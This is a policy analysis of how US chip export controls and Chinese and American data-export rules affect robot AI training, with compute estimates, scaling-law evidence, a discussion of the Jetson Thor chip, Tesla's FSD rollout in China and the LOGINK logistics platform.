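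General robot models are usually built on a small, openly available vision-language model. The blogger ameliakmichael reports that Figure AI's Helix uses one with 7 billion parameters, and argues that new frontier models therefore do little for robots at present. Once the base model reliably recognises the objects on a table, a better one doesn't improve the robot's grip. Slower frontier training in China does little harm to the country's robot makers at this stage, since they can already download suitable base models.

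### How much computation the training takes

Epoch AI estimates that, as of 6 August 2025, the largest models for robot manipulation took about 1 percent as much training compute as frontier models in other fields. Epoch collected 26 models that researchers had tested on real robots and fitted a trend line to the 14 that ranked among the five largest of their time. On that date, the trend line for robot models was at about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the line for frontier models was at about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

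| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (Physical Intelligence) | April 2025 | 6.1 × 10^22 | 0.01% |
| Helix (Figure AI) | February 2025 | 8.8 × 10^22 | 0.02% |
| RT-2 (Google DeepMind) | July 2023 | 5.7 × 10^23 | 0.11% |
| GR00T N1.5 (Nvidia) | June 2025 | 5.8 × 10^23 | 0.12% |
| Nvidia's Cosmos world model, adapted to control a robot (Meta) | June 2025 | 1.4 × 10^24 | 0.28% |

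So far, the best-known robot models are below 1 percent. The trend line runs above all the models from 2025, partly because Google used its large language model PaLM to plan robot tasks in 2022, a case Epoch calls an outlier.

Even these totals overstate the computing that robot developers do themselves. Epoch counts the full training history of every parameter that affects the robot's actions, which for π0.5 includes Google's training of the base model. Physical Intelligence's earlier model, π0, has the same total in Epoch's data despite its different robot training, so robot training is probably a small part of the total. Epoch looked at robot training separately for ten models, of which GR00T N1.5 used the most, about 10^23 FLOP.

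Epoch points to scarce robot data and the limits of robot hardware to explain the gap. It doubts that a lack of chips is the cause, because many of the strongest robot models come from labs that also train much larger models. That reasoning is weaker for start-ups, but Google seems to have little reason to withhold computing power that would improve its robots.

Robot models have grown since then. *Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026) puts most frontier robot models at 5 to 14 billion parameters, with Physical Intelligence's π0.7 at the lower end and Nvidia's DreamZero at the upper end. According to Huxiu's *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (2026), Nvidia presented GR00T 2 on 9 November 2026, having trained it on about 403,000 hours of video from wearable cameras, 10,000 hours from handheld grippers and 23,500 hours of teleoperation.

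A rough estimate of the computation is possible. DreamZero processes thousands of tokens for each 1.6 seconds of movement. If GR00T 2 processed 3,000 and had 14 billion parameters, one pass through its 436,500 hours would involve 2.9 trillion tokens and take:

6 × 14 billion × 2.9 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10^23 operations

That is about four times the total for π0.5, excluding any earlier training of the underlying video model. Nvidia may have used a different model size or made several passes over the data, so the true figure could easily be a few times higher or lower.

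### Where the chip limits would start to matter

The time a training run takes is the number of operations divided by the product of the number of chips, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach in practice. The table assumes 256 chips running at 40 percent of their peak. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and an H20 at 148 trillion. The last column is for data-centre chips just below the restricted range, which peak at 100 trillion.

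| Training run | 256 H100s | 256 H20s | 256 unrestricted chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, including its base model: 6.1 × 10^22 | 7 days | 47 days | 69 days |
| One pass through GR00T 2's data: 2.5 × 10^23 | 29 days | 6 months | 9 months |
| Largest 2025 model in Epoch's data: 1.4 × 10^24 | 5 months | 3 years | 4 years |
| A tenth of Grok 4: 5 × 10^25 | 16 years | 105 years | 155 years |

A Chinese company could therefore train a model like π0.5 from scratch on chips that need no licence. Starting from the downloaded base model would be much faster. The largest 2025 model would require more or better chips, but 3,000 H20s could train it in about three months.

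The limits become serious for a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which takes about 16,000 H100s or 109,000 H20s to finish in 90 days. The 16,000 H100s would be under 1 percent of China's total computing power at the end of 2025, and Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia could do the calculations in roughly three weeks. But a robot start-up would have to compete for those chips with China's chatbot developers, which have more revenue and are short of chips themselves.

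Renting computing power abroad would become difficult earlier. A data centre just under the limit in the November 2026 rule could perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days at 40 percent efficiency. That is 38 times what π0.5 took, but less than a twentieth of the total for the larger run.

Epoch's trend line for the training compute of robot models rises about 4.5-fold a year. If that continued, the leading models would reach 5 × 10^25 FLOP in the second half of 2027. The data are compatible with any date from mid-2026 to mid-2028, but the later dates look more likely because the 2025 models were below the trend line. The estimate assumes that developers will keep finding a use for the extra compute.

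### Whether robots improve with scale

Developers will pay for much larger training runs only if those runs make robots predictably better. The usual test is whether errors follow a power law, like the learning curve for inspection models. The exponent α, which was 0.3 in that example, measures how quickly errors fall.

Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, searched 327 papers on robot models for experiments that varied data, model size or compute. They found that success rates generally followed power laws in all three, and improved faster with scale than language models' performance does. There is least evidence on compute, because all the experiments on it came from one paper, while 20 papers had usable experiments on data and 11 had experiments on model size.

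Some of the scaling exponents cited for robots are much larger than a well-known one for language models. In the language-model study, the exponent for data was 0.095, so ten times the data reduced the error by about 20 percent. A study of robots that learned one task with more and more objects and surroundings found exponents between 0.446 and 0.844, which would mean a reduction of 64 to 86 percent for ten times as many. The two studies measured different things, and the robot study varied the number of objects and places, so ten times as many hours at the same table wouldn't have that effect. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* reports that the coefficients also depend heavily on how developers convert images into tokens, so it is risky to apply a curve from one design to another.

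Generalist AI ran the largest experiments, described in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025). It trained models of several sizes on up to 270,000 hours of recordings. Models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with 6 and 7 billion continued to learn. The researchers then fine-tuned models trained on different amounts of data, using 16 sets of tasks. More data before fine-tuning made errors smaller on all 16 sets and raised success rates on real robots in blind comparisons.

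Generalist concluded that robotics is "no longer limited by data". If small models stop learning while recordings keep arriving, at 10,000 hours a week for Generalist, the next improvement has to come from larger models and more chips. Training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the data takes a hundred times the computation. But Generalist didn't say how many operations it used to train its models, and its comparison of datasets led it to stress quality and variety over volume.

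Its next model, GEN-1, came out in April 2026. Generalist reported an average success rate of 99 percent, compared with 64 percent for GEN-0 and 19 percent for a model with no prior training. The averages match the three tasks for which it gave full comparisons:

| Task | No prior training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
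| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

This is a large improvement within five months, on tasks that factories and repair shops would pay for. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from scale, because Generalist not only gave GEN-1 more data and compute than its predecessor but also let the robots learn from their own attempts and changed both the training method and how the model runs. Generalist acknowledges that GEN-1 doesn't reach such rates on some other tasks.

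Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) gives the clearest sign that computation is becoming important. Generalist trained GEN-1.5 continuously for more than eight months because its error kept falling. The finished model could attempt a new task after one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, without further training. It succeeded 59 percent of the time on ten simple tasks, and 83 percent after five minutes of demonstrations and ten small adjustments to its parameters.

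Generalist let a training run continue for eight months, so it evidently found the additional computing useful, but it hasn't said how many chips it used. Eight months on only 256 H100s, at 40 percent efficiency, would come to about 2 × 10^24 operations, more than were used to train any 2025 robot model in Epoch's data. The same number of H20s would have needed four and a half years.

Limits on model size could still slow this trend. Chiam and colleagues point out that chatbot developers train the best model they can afford and then find the hardware to serve it, whereas a robot maker starts with the chip that fits in the robot. If that chip can run only 7 billion parameters fast enough, training on ten times the data takes ten times the computation, rather than the hundred times it would take if the model also grew tenfold.

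### Human video, generated video and simulation

Developers can also get around the shortage of robot recordings, but most ways of doing this take computing power. Nvidia's GR00T 2 is the latest example. Earlier models learned to predict movements, so they needed recordings that contained movements. GR00T 2 also predicts the next camera images, so it can learn from ordinary video of people at work. In a controlled experiment that Huxiu describes, Nvidia increased the amount of human video and tested the resulting models on 72 tasks with real robots. Average progress through a task rose from 50 to 70 percent.

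The model also learned new tasks quickly. On 50 tasks new to the robot, the model succeeded 40 percent of the time without any demonstration, 71 percent after one and 95 percent after five. The five demonstrations took less than three minutes to record, and the fine-tuning took half an hour on one RTX 5090, a gaming card. That card is fast enough to fall under the export rules, but a chip with a quarter of its speed and enough memory would fall outside them and could do the same fine-tuning in about two hours.

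World models go further and create new recordings. Nvidia promotes its DreamGen pipeline as a way to avoid the manual demonstrations that robot models otherwise need for every new task and place. The developer fine-tunes a video model on recordings of a particular robot, then gives it a starting image and an instruction. The model generates a video of the robot doing the task, and a second model estimates which joint movements would have produced those images. The developer then trains the robot model on the videos paired with the estimated movements.

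The largest Cosmos model, which supplied training data for GR00T N1, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, almost 50 times the total for π0.5. Epoch counts only parameters that control the robot, so its compute figure for GR00T N1 excludes the operations used to train Cosmos. Robots therefore depend on more computation than the comparison with frontier models suggests.

Generating the videos takes computation too. Suppose a world model with 14 billion parameters uses 3,000 tokens for 1.6 seconds of video and needs 35 passes to turn noise into a clear picture:

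2 × 14 billion × 3,000 × 35 ≈ 2.9 × 10^15 operations for 1.6 seconds

An hour of synthetic data then takes about 6.6 × 10^18 operations, or nearly five hours on one H100 at 40 percent efficiency. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, that hour of data costs about $12, less than a third of the $39 for an hour of teleoperation at a large Chinese site. Generating 10 million hours, the CAICT target, would take 6.6 × 10^25 operations, more than the run that needed 109,000 H20s. The assumptions are loose, and better picture quality would require more computing, but they show how developers who generate data to make up for a shortage of recordings could run short of chips instead.

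American chip controls make it harder for Chinese companies to train general robot models, but for now Nvidia softens this effect by publishing its own. According to The Robot Report, Nvidia's open Cosmos and GR00T models let developers skip the expensive first phase of training, and Chinese developers can download them from Hugging Face. Nvidia has also published 100,000 hours of human video and planned to release the weights of GR00T 2 in December 2026.

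Conventional simulators use the laws of physics to calculate how objects move. A robot can practise in thousands of copies of a simulated room at once, so the amount of practice depends on the number of chips. A person steering a real robot can provide at most 24 hours of practice a day. Simulation has worked well for teaching robots to walk, and researchers now also use it to teach them to align gears, connect cables and assemble small parts (Docca, 2026, *Practice Makes Precise*, Nvidia).

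### General-purpose AI as the robot's controller

The chip controls would matter much more if frontier language models replaced specialised robot models. ameliakmichael sees several ways this could happen. A sufficiently capable model might control robots itself or direct smaller models that do. It might also build far more realistic simulators, infer the movements missing from existing video, or invent better training methods. Robots could then improve suddenly when a new frontier model appeared, even if the supply of recordings had hardly changed.

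Language models have already made progress on direct control of robots, which the essay treats as a distant possibility. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 74.8 percent of the tasks in RoboLab-120, a simulated test, and beat several specialised robot models, according to Huxiu. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, up from 27.6 percent for its predecessor. GPT-6 Astra scored only 29.8 percent on RoboDojo, so success still depends heavily on the tasks and on the software around the model.

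Speed is the main obstacle. GPT-6 Astra took 18.56 seconds on average to choose an action in the RoboLab test, which is too slow to catch a falling cup that reaches the floor in less than half a second. A smaller version of GR00T 2 predicts a movement in 0.124 seconds on a humanoid robot's onboard chip, about 150 times faster.

Dividing the work between two models avoids this problem. Nvidia had a reasoning model plan the assembly of three types of toy and check progress, while GR00T 2 carried out the movements. The robot succeeded in 97 or 98 out of 100 attempts at each toy, compared with 71 to 84 when GR00T 2 was used alone. The reasoning model detected when a part had fallen and started a recovery.

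A Chinese robot maker can't use the best American models for planning, but the best Chinese open-weight model trailed the frontier by only about three months in December 2026. That delay matters little for a task like checking whether a toy wheel has come off. It would matter a lot if frontier models learned to build simulators or design robot models on their own, because each advance in training compute would then also improve robots. The evidence for that is still weak, since, as ameliakmichael notes, coding agents have been useful in many fields without greatly speeding up robotics so far.

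### The missing data on touch and force

The usual objection to all these methods is that robots fail mostly when they touch something. When a person pushes a plug into a socket, the last few millimetres depend on friction and on how much the plug bends, and the hand hides them from the camera. A simulator can only approximate the friction. A world model trained on video will produce a plausible picture of the plug going in, whether or not the same push would work in reality. *GR00T N1* (2025), the paper on Nvidia's first humanoid model, described real recordings from humanoids as costly and slow to collect. Huxiu lists touch, contact force and precise handling among the problems that GR00T 2 leaves for others to solve.

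The results from both companies support this reply up to a point. GR00T 2 still needed 23,500 hours of teleoperation, and the model needs some general movement data from a new robot before it can adapt to it. GEN-1 used no robot recordings in its first phase of training, but it needed about an hour of them for each task it mastered. Generalist's wearable devices record people's hands in contact with real objects, which makes their data more useful than video alone. GEN-1.5 used no simulated data in its training.

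But the amounts of real data needed have become small. If a robot needs a few minutes of contact data for a first attempt and an hour of it to become reliable, a company doesn't need a national network of training grounds to teach it one job. A factory needs more real data when it wants fewer errors. A robot that does a job 1,000 times a day fails 50 times at a 95 percent success rate and ten times at 99 percent, and each failure may stop the line. Engineers can find the causes of those last failures only on the line itself, with its particular parts and wear. Luong's argument is strongest for this last stage of making a good robot dependable.

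The supply of robot data is also growing quickly. Generalist's collection nearly doubled in five months. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites an Epoch AI figure that datasets for language models have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. At this rate, data may stop being the scarcest input for the best-funded robot developers within a year or two. The number of chips would then begin to limit them, as it limits language model developers. Smaller companies that fine-tune other people's models would still be short of good recordings, and chip controls would hardly affect them.

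### Nvidia's chip inside Chinese robots

Many robots run their trained models on an onboard Nvidia chip. The Chinese company Unitree uses the Jetson Thor, Nvidia's newest processor for robots. China Daily's *Nvidia to partner with Unitree Robotics on robotics system* (2026) reported that Nvidia chose Unitree's H2 as the body of a standard humanoid for researchers, with hands from the Singapore company Sharpa. The small version of GR00T 2 runs on the Jetson Thor in Unitree's G1.

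Thor performs up to 2,070 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, has 128 gigabytes of memory and draws at most 130 watts, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *NVIDIA Blackwell-powered Jetson Thor Now Available, Accelerating the Age of General Robotics*. The speed assumes that half the numbers in a calculation are zeros, which the chip skips. The export rules count the speed without this shortcut, about 1,035 trillion, so the total processing performance (TPP) is:

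TPP = 1,035 × 4 = 4,140

The threshold for chips outside data centres is 4,800, so entry 3A090 doesn't cover Thor, though it would cover a version 16 percent faster. Nvidia's compliance guide (2025) lists the developer kit for Thor's car version under 4A994.l, a less sensitive class. Civilian customers in China generally don't need a licence for goods in that class, but military users and blacklisted companies do.

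Thor falls outside the controls only because Nvidia did not design or market it for data centres. Its area is around 400 square millimetres, which gives it a performance density of about 10. A data-centre chip with these figures would be in the upper tier, alongside the H100.

None of the 2026 measures changes this. The January policy made it easier to sell chips the entry already covers. The November rule applies to data centres, so it wouldn't affect 2,900 robots with one Thor each, even though their combined TPP would exceed the rule's limit of 12,000,000.

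The question will probably come up again with the next generation of robot chips. Thor's TPP is about 4,140, nearly four times the 1,100 of its predecessor, Orin. Another increase of that size would take a robot chip to around 15,700, more than three times the threshold. Nvidia advertises a larger gain in AI performance, 7.5 times, but this compares 4-bit operations on Thor with 8-bit operations on Orin.

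### Running the model outside the robot

Some robot models need more computing power than Thor has. DreamZero, with 14 billion parameters, needed two Nvidia GB200 processors to run seven times a second, and Thor has about a tenth of the computing power of a single B200. Such processors also draw too much power for a robot to carry one. According to Chiam and colleagues, one Blackwell data-centre chip draws 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts, while a humanoid's battery stores about 2 kilowatt-hours and also has to power the robot's movement.

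They expect many robots to send the heavy calculations to a nearby data centre and keep only fast control and safety functions on board. In their test, one B300, Nvidia's strongest chip of that generation, could run DreamZero for seven robots at once. Each calculation covered the next 1.6 seconds of movement, and 99 percent of the results arrived within 1.16 seconds. However, the test used a shortened calculation and didn't check whether the robots still did their tasks well. With more than seven robots per chip, this approach needs a smaller amount of advanced silicon than putting a Thor in every robot.

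Under such an arrangement, the existing controls would affect robots. A Chinese company is not allowed to buy B300s, and if it rented them in a data centre abroad, it would reach the November limit at about 200 chips, enough for some 1,400 robots. In China it could use Huawei's Ascend 950. A B300 can serve about seven robots and is about seven times as fast as an Ascend at 4-bit arithmetic, so the company would need roughly one Ascend per robot, and each chip would have little time to spare before its robot stalled.

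China could supply one Ascend chip per robot for a small fleet. It shipped 14,400 humanoids in 2025, and equipping that many would take about 1 percent of the 1.5 million chips that Huawei is expected to make in 2026. A million robots would take two-thirds of that output and compete directly with language model training for chips. China's obvious alternative would then be to run small models on cheap onboard chips, and Nvidia's small version of GR00T 2 shows that this can work.

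### What a ban on onboard chips would achieve

Chinese companies already have partial substitutes for Thor. The carmaker XPeng put three of its own Turing chips, which it rates at a combined 2,250 trillion operations a second, into the IRON humanoid it presented in November 2025. Other Chinese firms sell slower processors for robots and cars. Onboard chips are also easier for China to make than data-centre chips in one important respect, because they use conventional memory and so aren't affected by the shortage of high-bandwidth memory that limits Huawei.

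Manufacturing is the weaker point for Chinese designers of fast car chips, who have mostly relied on TSMC in Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can already influence that work, because since 2025 it has presumed that advanced chips from manufacturers like TSMC fall under entry 3A090 unless an approved designer or packaging company shows otherwise. Banning Thor while still letting TSMC make XPeng's chips would mainly move orders from one TSMC customer to another.

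If both routes closed, Chinese robot makers would depend on SMIC's older processes. Suppose an SMIC chip matched Thor's performance but drew 50% more power, 195 watts instead of 130. A humanoid that uses 400 watts in total with Thor could work for five hours on a 2-kilowatt-hour battery. With the Chinese chip, it would last about four hours and 20 minutes. A factory could manage this by changing batteries more often.

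The greater burden of the switch would be engineering time. Developers would have to adapt their models and control software to a new chip and would lose Nvidia's ready-made tools. The work could take a company from a few months to more than a year. This delay would occur only once, and each company that completed the move would have less reason to return to Nvidia.

Restricting sales of Thor to China would directly cost Nvidia little at present. Thor sells for $3,499, according to The Independent's *Nvidia launches ‘robot brain’ for ultra-powerful AI humanoid machines*, so selling one for every humanoid that China shipped in 2025 would have brought in about $50 million. But to cover Thor and any slightly slower version, BIS might have to lower the threshold from 4,800 to around 2,000, which would also cover the chips that Nvidia sells to Chinese carmakers and many gaming cards that need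 no licence today. Requiring licences only for named robot makers would avoid this, but those companies could easily buy such a small, inexpensive module through someone else. The tracking software that Nvidia announced at the end of November 2026 might not detect this, because it covers chips that cloud companies abroad rent out, and a robot may never connect to the internet.

A ban would also remove a safeguard. Updates for the Unitree humanoid that Nvidia sells to researchers have to pass through Nvidia's chip, which checks that the code is genuine, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Nvidia to Work with US, European Humanoid Robot Makers* (2026). American universities plan to use these robots, and lawmakers who accuse Unitree of ties to the Chinese military would hardly prefer a version with a Chinese chip. (Some of them would rather keep the robots out altogether.)

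A ban on Thor therefore doesn't look worthwhile while most robot models are small enough for several Chinese chips to run. The case for a ban would be stronger if models grew faster than Chinese onboard chips improved. Washington will probably have to take a position when Thor's successor arrives, because Nvidia will then need a licence, an exception or another slowed-down version for China.

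## Driving and shipping data: rules on who may collect and move it

Cars already record the physical world while their owners use them for something else, as robot makers hope their machines will one day. Tesla, the American carmaker, uses video clips from customers' cars to train its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD). For years it couldn't do this in China because of a Chinese data rule and an American chip rule.

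### Tesla's bind in China

On 29 January 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that China would not let Tesla send its training video abroad and that "the U.S. government won't let us do training in China", according to *Elon Musk’s dream of Tesla robotaxis has been stymied in China* (Hetzner, 2025). A transcript of the call in Fortune (2025) garbles the first statement into nearly its opposite, but Musk then calls the situation "a bit of a quandary", which makes sense only in Hetzner's version.

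The second half of the statement was loose. American rules restrict the chips a company may ship to China, whoever owns the data centre, but they don't forbid training there on weaker ones. Suppose Tesla wanted to adapt a driving model with 5 billion parameters to Chinese roads, using 100,000 hours of local video at 1,000 tokens a second. One pass through the video would take:

6 × 5 billion × 360 billion ≈ 1.1 × 10^22 operations

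A cluster of 256 data-centre chips just below the restricted range, running at 40 percent of peak speed, could do this in about 12 days. These numbers are invented. Training the whole system from scratch on video from around the world would take far more computing. Musk was probably right that Tesla couldn't repeat in Shanghai what it does at its large data centre in Texas, but a smaller job was possible.

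Neither rule alone would have been much of an obstacle. Without the data rule, Tesla could have sent the video to Texas, and without the chip rule, it could have built a copy of the Texas data centre in China.

### From internet video to a local training centre

Tesla's first workaround was to train on publicly available internet videos of Chinese streets and to practise in a simulator. Musk gave the example of bus lanes, which in China are open to other cars only at certain hours. A driver who enters at the wrong time is fined automatically, so the car has to read the sign and check the time. A simulator can teach a rule like that, but internet video doesn't show what the driver did with the wheel and pedals.

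On 25 February 2025, Tesla released a version of its assisted-driving software for Chinese city streets. It did less than the American version, according to 林's *特斯拉V14在华开启推送，FSD这次终于来了？* (2026), and Tesla ended a free trial early that March. The company had to suspend the rollout until regulators approved it, according to AsiaOne's *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough* (2026).

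Tesla finished a data centre in Shanghai in October 2021 to store the data from all the cars it sells in mainland China, but it lacked the computing power to train on those data. In February 2026 a Tesla vice president said that a training centre in China was now running with "sufficient computing power", but didn't say how much or on which chips (Electrek, *Tesla now has AI training capability in China*). National Business Daily (2026) reports that the centre is in Lingang, on the edge of Shanghai, that Tesla uses maps from the Chinese company Baidu, and that its cars have passed four certifications for vehicle-data security. Nvidia had sold no H200s in China by late February, so the centre probably opened without any chips licensed under that year's looser American policy.

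Approval of the product took longer. In August 2026, Tesla denied rumours that it had abandoned the Shanghai data centre and reported the rumours to the police (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla denies rumors it's abandoning 'Full Self-Driving' push in China*). On 4 December it began to send the upgrade to customers. Only cars with Tesla's newer onboard computer, AI4, can receive it. The car can now change lanes and handle intersections and roundabouts in Chinese cities while the driver supervises, but the driver has to take over at motorway toll stations.

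Zhitong Finance (2026), citing a Chinese representative, describes this as a "partial approval". The day before the rollout, Musk told shareholders that he hoped for broader approval that month. TechNode's *Tesla begins FSD-based assisted-driving rollout in China* (2026) points out that the rollout doesn't show that regulators have granted this broader approval.

The suspension lasted 21 months, the last ten of them after the training centre had opened. For at least those ten months, Tesla was waiting for permission to deploy its software, not for chips or data. Meanwhile, BYD and the car brands that work with Huawei extended their city-driving functions to more models. Tesla's sales in China fell 15 percent in the first ten months of 2026, to 389,905 cars, but the whole electric-car market also shrank, and nobody has shown how much the missing software contributed to the fall.

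The case supports Luong's argument only in part. Electrek judges that China's rules cancelled Tesla's data advantage there, but that Tesla still stayed ahead of other companies for a while because of what it had learned in North America. If so, much of driving skill carries over between countries, and local recordings are needed mostly for local features such as signs, bus lanes and drivers' habits. Those recordings would then give a country's own carmakers more of an advantage at home than abroad.

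### How data may leave China

Chinese law regulates the export of two kinds of data: personal information and "important data". Other data may leave freely, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the agency in charge. Important data are, roughly, data that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if they leaked or someone misused them. That is too vague for a company to apply, so eight authorities issued guidelines for the car industry in January 2026. By these guidelines, which Geopolitechs' *China Issues Formal Guidelines on Cross-Border Transfers of Automotive Data* translates, an export goes through the following steps:

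1. The company sorts its data and files a catalogue of what is important with the authorities.
2. If the data include coordinates, images or laser scans that count as mapping data, it first needs separate approval under the mapping rules.
3. It works out which procedure applies. Any amount of important data requires a security assessment. So does personal information on a million people or more in a year, or sensitive personal information, such as a driver's movements, on 10,000. For smaller amounts, a standard contract with the foreign recipient or a certificate is enough, and below 100,000 people the company needs neither unless the information is sensitive.
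4. For a security assessment, the company examines the risks itself, fixes what it finds and applies to the Cyberspace Administration. It may send the data only once it has passed, and has to apply again if circumstances change.

A company can't avoid the export rules by keeping the data on a Chinese server and letting engineers abroad view it, because remote access counts as an export. It also may not split a large transfer into small ones to get around them.

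Under the guidelines, driving data is "important" if it includes more than 2,000 hours of original footage from real surroundings, more than 10 million original pictures, or recordings from more than 100,000 vehicles in China, according to the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026). A video is also important if it shows a face at least 32 pixels wide or a number plate at least 16 pixels high, unless the company has blurred them. A fleet of 100,000 cars would record 2,000 hours of footage in 72 seconds of driving. Nvidia used more than 400,000 hours of human video for its latest robot model, so 2,000 hours is very little by the standards of AI training, and almost any dataset worth training on is important data.

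The guidelines also cover what a developer makes from the recordings. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, notes that they list the algorithms, training data and extracted features of automated driving, along with the code that controls a car factory's machines. Huld, in *China’s New Vehicle Data Export Guidelines*, gives the example of driver-decision datasets, which record the gear, the pedals and the angle of the steering wheel. These can become important data when a company combines them with camera or radar recordings that reveal, for example, a military site or a month of a city's traffic. A carmaker that trains a model in Shanghai therefore can't count on being allowed to send its parameters to Texas, even if the data stays in China. According to Han Kun, software that is built into a car and can't be extracted is exempt, which allows companies to export Chinese cars with driver assistance.

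Free-trade zones loosen the export rules somewhat. Each zone may publish a "negative list", and companies registered there may export any data not on it. A list from one zone also applies in the others, as Cory told the US-China commission, and by June 2025 the lists covered 17 sectors. But they must be consistent with the national classification. The Beijing city government's list, *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025 版）*, still includes training images, driver decisions and algorithm parameters from automated driving. For model training, it raises the limit on sensitive personal information from 10,000 people to 50,000. It also exempts data from authorised road tests in Beijing's zone for self-driving cars, once the authorities' processing requirements are met. Its section on AI training data covers text, sound and pictures but not video, so it probably doesn't make recordings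 from robots easier to export.

Han Kun observes that mapping work generally has to stay with licensed companies inside China, so few firms export such data by the official route. Penalties have also grown. Since January 2026, Cory notes, a company that seriously violates the cybersecurity law can be fined up to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) or lose its business licence. Losing the licence would hurt Tesla, which has a factory in Shanghai, far more than the fine.

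### The American rule on bulk data

The United States has its own rule on outbound data, but it protects people rather than industrial know-how. The Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data took effect in April 2025, with some compliance duties following in October. It restricts deals that would give China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or companies and people tied to them, access to large amounts of data on Americans. A dataset counts as bulk if it passes one of these thresholds within 12 months:

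| Kind of data | More than |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other biological profiles, such as proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints | 1,000 people |
| Location to within 1,000 metres | 1,000 devices |
| Health or personal finances | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as names with device numbers | 100,000 people |

The rule covers certain data about government sites and employees in any amount. It forbids selling covered data to the listed countries, and Americans who sell it to buyers elsewhere must contractually bar them from reselling it to those countries. Ordinary supplier, employment and investment agreements are allowed if the company meets federal security requirements, unless they involve human biological data.

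The rule excludes data that don't relate to an individual, even trade secrets, so most industrial data fall outside it. An American plant may sell a Chinese company pictures of its cracked castings, and Amazon could in principle sell the paths of its warehouse robots. It is less clear how the rule applies to recordings of people at work. Sunday Robotics could probably sell the hand movements from its sensor gloves to a Chinese robot maker if it removed names and addresses. Faces in the background of a video count as biometric identifiers only if someone uses them to recognise people.

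Logistics is where the rule comes closest to covering data about the physical economy. A haulage company with more than 1,000 trucks knows where each driver is to within a few metres, and the rule probably covers that location data. The company could still sell figures on how long its trucks wait at each port, which would be more useful to a planning model than any driver's route.

The Justice Department could legally extend the rule to industrial data just by adding a category, but the category would be hard to write. "Manufacturing data" includes the drawings, test results and machine logs that American companies send to Chinese suppliers every day, and a ban would interrupt that trade long before it slowed model training.

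European privacy law already has this kind of effect, more or less by accident. Under it, battery measurements that a carmaker has linked to a vehicle's identification number can count as personal data. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese companies must then complete the required procedures before sending the measurements to their research centres in China, which directly affects how they improve their batteries.

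### LOGINK and the world's ports

Shipping provides an example of a government gathering foreign data instead of restricting its own. LOGINK, formally the National Transportation and Logistics Public Information Platform, is a data network overseen by China's transport ministry. It grew out of a project that Zhejiang province started in 2007, and it lets ports, carriers and freight companies exchange records for free on the location of ships, trucks and containers and the status of deliveries. LOGINK connected with port systems in Japan and South Korea in 2010, and by 2022 it had agreements with more than 20 ports outside China, including some in Malaysia, the Gulf and Europe. Its commercial partners include Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics arm.

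A port that signs an agreement may share only some of its data. Some links carry little more than arrival times and container status, and most of the terms are not public.

In response, Congress used the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024 to bar the Pentagon from contracting with companies that supply data to LOGINK, and to bar American port authorities that take certain federal grants from using the platform. American ports were not known to be using it. A container from Houston still appears in LOGINK's records if it passes through a foreign port that shares its data with the platform, and that port and its government decide whether to share.

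The American worry is mainly about intelligence gathering. The US military ships much of its equipment through commercial ports, so a government that can follow containers may learn where ammunition or spare parts are going. There is also a commercial risk, because a Chinese shipping line that could see its rivals' cargo, customers and delays would know which customers to approach and how much to charge. Neither kind of harm requires AI, and a single record can be enough to cause it.

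In training a model, by contrast, a single record hardly matters, and the data's value depends on how much the whole collection adds. Suppose the foreign ports together handled 100 million containers a year, with 20 status records per container and ten tokens per record, for a total of 20 billion tokens. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on them would take 1.2 × 10^20 operations, which one unrestricted chip could do in about five weeks, so chip controls would have no effect on such a model.

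It is less clear that the model would be worth much. Most of the world's largest container ports are in China, and Shanghai alone handles more than 50 million standard containers a year, so Chinese developers already have plenty of examples of how containers move through a port. The foreign records would add data on the other end of each voyage and on how ports elsewhere differ, which could help predict delays along a whole route and improve Chinese logistics somewhat. There is little public evidence that anyone has trained a significant model on LOGINK data, so for now the case against the platform rests on espionage and unfair competition.

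China restricts exports of the same kind of data collected at home. Beijing's list requires a security assessment before a logistics company exports detailed operating data from major Chinese ports, or truck positions accurate to within a kilometre and updated more than once an hour. Customs records on more than 10,000 companies or 100,000 declarations a year also need an assessment if they could reveal how strategic industries are doing. The list exempts the container movements and loading plans that international trade depends on. Cory sums up Beijing's approach as "control the outflow, expand the inflow". The vehicle guidelines fit this description because they let a company bring foreign data into China, process them there and send them out again without an assessment, provided it adds no Chinese personal or important data.

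### What it takes to control access to data

A government that wants to keep data from a rival has to define that data clearly enough for companies to know what they may not send. China's threshold of 2,000 hours of footage is usable because anyone can count hours. Its clause on data that might affect "industry competitiveness" is too vague to be usable, and Han Kun advises companies to argue each case or ask the regulator. Vague rules give a government discretion, but they also stop harmless transfers by firms that want to avoid the risk.

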